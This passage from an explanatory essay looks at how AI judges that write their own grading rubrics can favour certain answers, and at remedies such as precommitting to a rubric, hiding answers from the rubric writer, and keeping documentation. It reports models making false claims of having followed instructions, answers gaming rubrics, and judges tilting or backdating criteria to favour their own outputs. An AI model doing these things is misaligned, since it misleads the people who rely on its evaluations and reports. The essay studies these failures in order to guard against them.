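It also helps to record each change, with the reason for it and what the reviser knew at the time. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang and colleagues give the model a history of the criteria it has added and removed, including proposals that failed. They use this history to guide the next revision, but an auditor could use it to check whether the rejected proposals had something in common, such as hurting one kind of answer.

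After the last change to the rubric, the judge should rescore every answer. If it adds a criterion after marking 60 of 100 answers and applies it only to the other 40, it has judged the two groups by different standards. In the test with three models, *RubricCraft* regrades the same stored outputs after each revision, so any change in the scores comes from the rubric or from the judge's inconsistency. Reporting the results under both the original and the final rubric would also show whether the revision changed the winner.

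A rubric used in training may need several revisions, because the model's answers keep changing. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes adding criteria during training by comparing answers. Some of the new criteria penalised answers that gamed the rubric, for instance by listing far too many points. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that every answer already meets. A model looks for differences between the answers and writes a new criterion from each, with the same weight as the old one. The model writing the criteria therefore can't change the weights, but it can still choose which difference to reward. A developer could reduce the risk of a biased choice by drawing the new criteria from one batch of requests and applying them only to later batches.

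Revising the criteria on separate practice cases only prevents the reviser from fitting them to particular answers. If one model's answers are always brief, a reviser who likes that model can learn this from the practice cases and add a criterion that rewards brevity. The practice answers should therefore come from a mixture of sources, with names removed, and preferably not from the models being compared.

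### What the other remedies block

Other remedies act at different points, and most of them can be combined.

| Remedy | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rubric without the labels or answers | Fitting criteria to a known winner | Filters and rewards that use the labels later |
| Having people write the rubric | The model's own preferences in the criteria | People's preferences, and their knowledge of the candidates |
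| Using a different model as rubric writer | A model writing the standard for its own answers | Tastes and mistakes that models share |
| Judging one criterion at a time | One impression colouring every mark | The choice of criteria and weights |
| Declaring trade-offs beforehand | Settling conflicts to suit a favourite | The choice of which criteria take priority |
| Documenting the criteria | Unrecorded changes, if the record is honest | Bias that nobody looks for |

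The most developed example of the first remedy is ReVeR, an October 2026 system in which Liu and Wang hide the answers and labels from the rubric writer. On eleven sets of answer pairs, it picked the preferred answer 68.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.3 per cent for the best rival rubric system, which learned from rubrics written by contrasting preferred and rejected answers. ReVeR's rubrics were also closer to those of experts. Closeness was scored out of 100 by combining how many of the experts' criteria a rubric included with how many of its own criteria matched one of theirs. ReVeR scored 32.1 on general chat, compared with 23.6 for the closest rival, and 46.3 on following instructions, compared with 34.9.

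Hiding the answers may not explain the whole difference, because the two systems also differ in size and training data, and ReVeR's judge can run code. Liu and Wang also used the rival system's verdicts to train a model, which learned to claim that it had followed instructions. It did so in 56 of 541 answers, up from one before training. With ReVeR as the reward, at most two answers made this claim. Much of this second difference is probably due to ReVeR's judge, which can count the words in an answer with a program, so a false claim about length does not help.

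The labels can still influence a rubric writer that is never shown them. The further training mentioned earlier rewarded ReVeR's writer for agreeing with the labels. Accuracy rose to 69.1 per cent, but the match with expert criteria fell to 27.0 on chat and 38.1 on instructions. General qualities such as accuracy tended to replace explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. Liu and Wang attribute this to the treatment of ties. Ties received no reward, and a quality marked out of 100 separates two answers more often than a rule that both may pass, so the writer learned to produce criteria that separate answers, even if they left out requirements in the request.

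Judges reached much better verdicts with human-written rubrics in the comparison described earlier. But these rubrics are expensive, and their content depends on who writes them. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, dietitians set exact limits on sugar, while lay users cared more about layout and plain language. People can also tailor criteria to suit a conclusion they prefer, as readily as a model might, so they too should write the rubric before they see the answers.

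Using a different model to write the rubric is cheaper, but its judgement may not be very independent of the first model's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a program from another company that returns only probabilities. When Jev was most confident but disagreed with human markers, the language models gave the same answer as Jev 96.0 per cent of the time. Independent errors would have matched about half the time. Some of these apparent errors may reflect marking conventions that the human markers followed but the rubric did not state. The study also tested how models apply criteria, not how they write them, but models that make the same mistakes when judging may well leave out the same criteria when writing a rubric.

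Judging one criterion at a time is meant to prevent the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every individual mark. It also gives the judge less chance to reweight the criteria, if a program adds up the marks. Rao and Callison-Burch had their judges mark the criteria both separately and together, and reached the same main conclusions about accuracy and shared errors. They were not testing for favouritism, so separate marking might still reduce it. However, separate marking cannot correct a rubric that already suits one answer. The Proof-Before-Preference procedure described earlier has the same limitation.

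A declared trade-off says in advance what happens when criteria conflict. ReVeR divides its criteria into hard rules, which an answer passes or fails, and principles, which the judge marks from 0 to 100:

score = (hard rules passed) + (sum of principle marks) / (101 × number of principles)

The second part is always less than 1, so perfect marks on every principle cannot make up for one failed rule. An answer that passes two rules scores at most 2.99, and one that passes three scores at least 3. This stops the judge from letting good style offset a missing requirement, but the rubric writer still chooses the hard rules. In the running example, a minimum of 6 for accuracy eliminated answer B, but the same minimum for clarity would eliminate answer A. The declaration therefore has to include the hard rules, and the writer should make it before seeing either answer.

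*LLJ Cards*, published in September 2026, is the fullest guide to documentation. Its 45 questions cover how evaluators chose, changed and validated their criteria, what the criteria miss, and whose values they embed. Chehbouni and colleagues also ask which prompts and settings evaluators tried before the final version, when they decided to stop refining, and how the judge's output becomes a score. An evaluator who had tried ten rubrics and kept the most flattering one would have to disclose this to answer the question about earlier versions honestly.

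Chehbouni and colleagues did not test whether completing the cards changes anyone's behaviour, and experience with clinical trials gives some reason to doubt that it does. If a model fills in the cards, its explanation of how it chose the criteria may also be a rationalization. Dated drafts and a list of who had access to the answers would be better evidence than that explanation.

### Why a model can precommit and still be partial

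A model can guess what an answer will be like before seeing it. Suppose a model's own answers are usually clear but less accurate than a rival's. Its answer has B's scores in 80 of 100 comparisons and A's scores in the other 20. The model's answers win 20 times if it gives accuracy 60 per cent of the weight, and 80 times if it gives accuracy 30 per cent. It can fix and publish either weight before anyone has written an answer, then apply it perfectly.

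The same could happen in public procurement. A municipality that wants its usual contractor to win can publish a requirement for local experience long before any bids arrive. The requirement would satisfy the Greek case's rule against late changes, but might already have decided who wins.

A model can also precommit to less than it appears to. A rubric without weights can leave the result open, as can a clinical trial that registers "improvement" as its outcome without saying how or when to measure it. Even if the weights are fixed, the judge could still influence the result by choosing the marking scale, the pass mark or the tie-break rule later. And if the model writes 20 rubrics in advance but registers none of them, it can wait for the answers and then present the rubric that suits it best as its original plan. To prevent this, someone else needs to hold a dated copy of a single complete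 rubric.

To test whether a model's expectations bias its criteria, an experimenter could change those expectations. In one conversation, the experimenter tells the model that its own answers tend to be clear but inaccurate, and in another that they tend to be accurate but unclear. Each time, the model then writes a rubric for the same question without seeing any answers. If it gives clarity more weight in the first conversation than in the second, it has tailored the criteria to the result it expects.

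Hiding which models will compete makes such predictions harder, but a rubric writer that knows its own answer will be among them can still choose criteria that suit its habits. A developer could take the final choice of weights away from the rubric writer. For example, people who don't know the candidates could agree on a range for each weight, and a program could then draw the exact figures at random. The developer could also report how often each answer wins across those ranges instead of naming a single winner, so readers can see how much the result depends on the weights.
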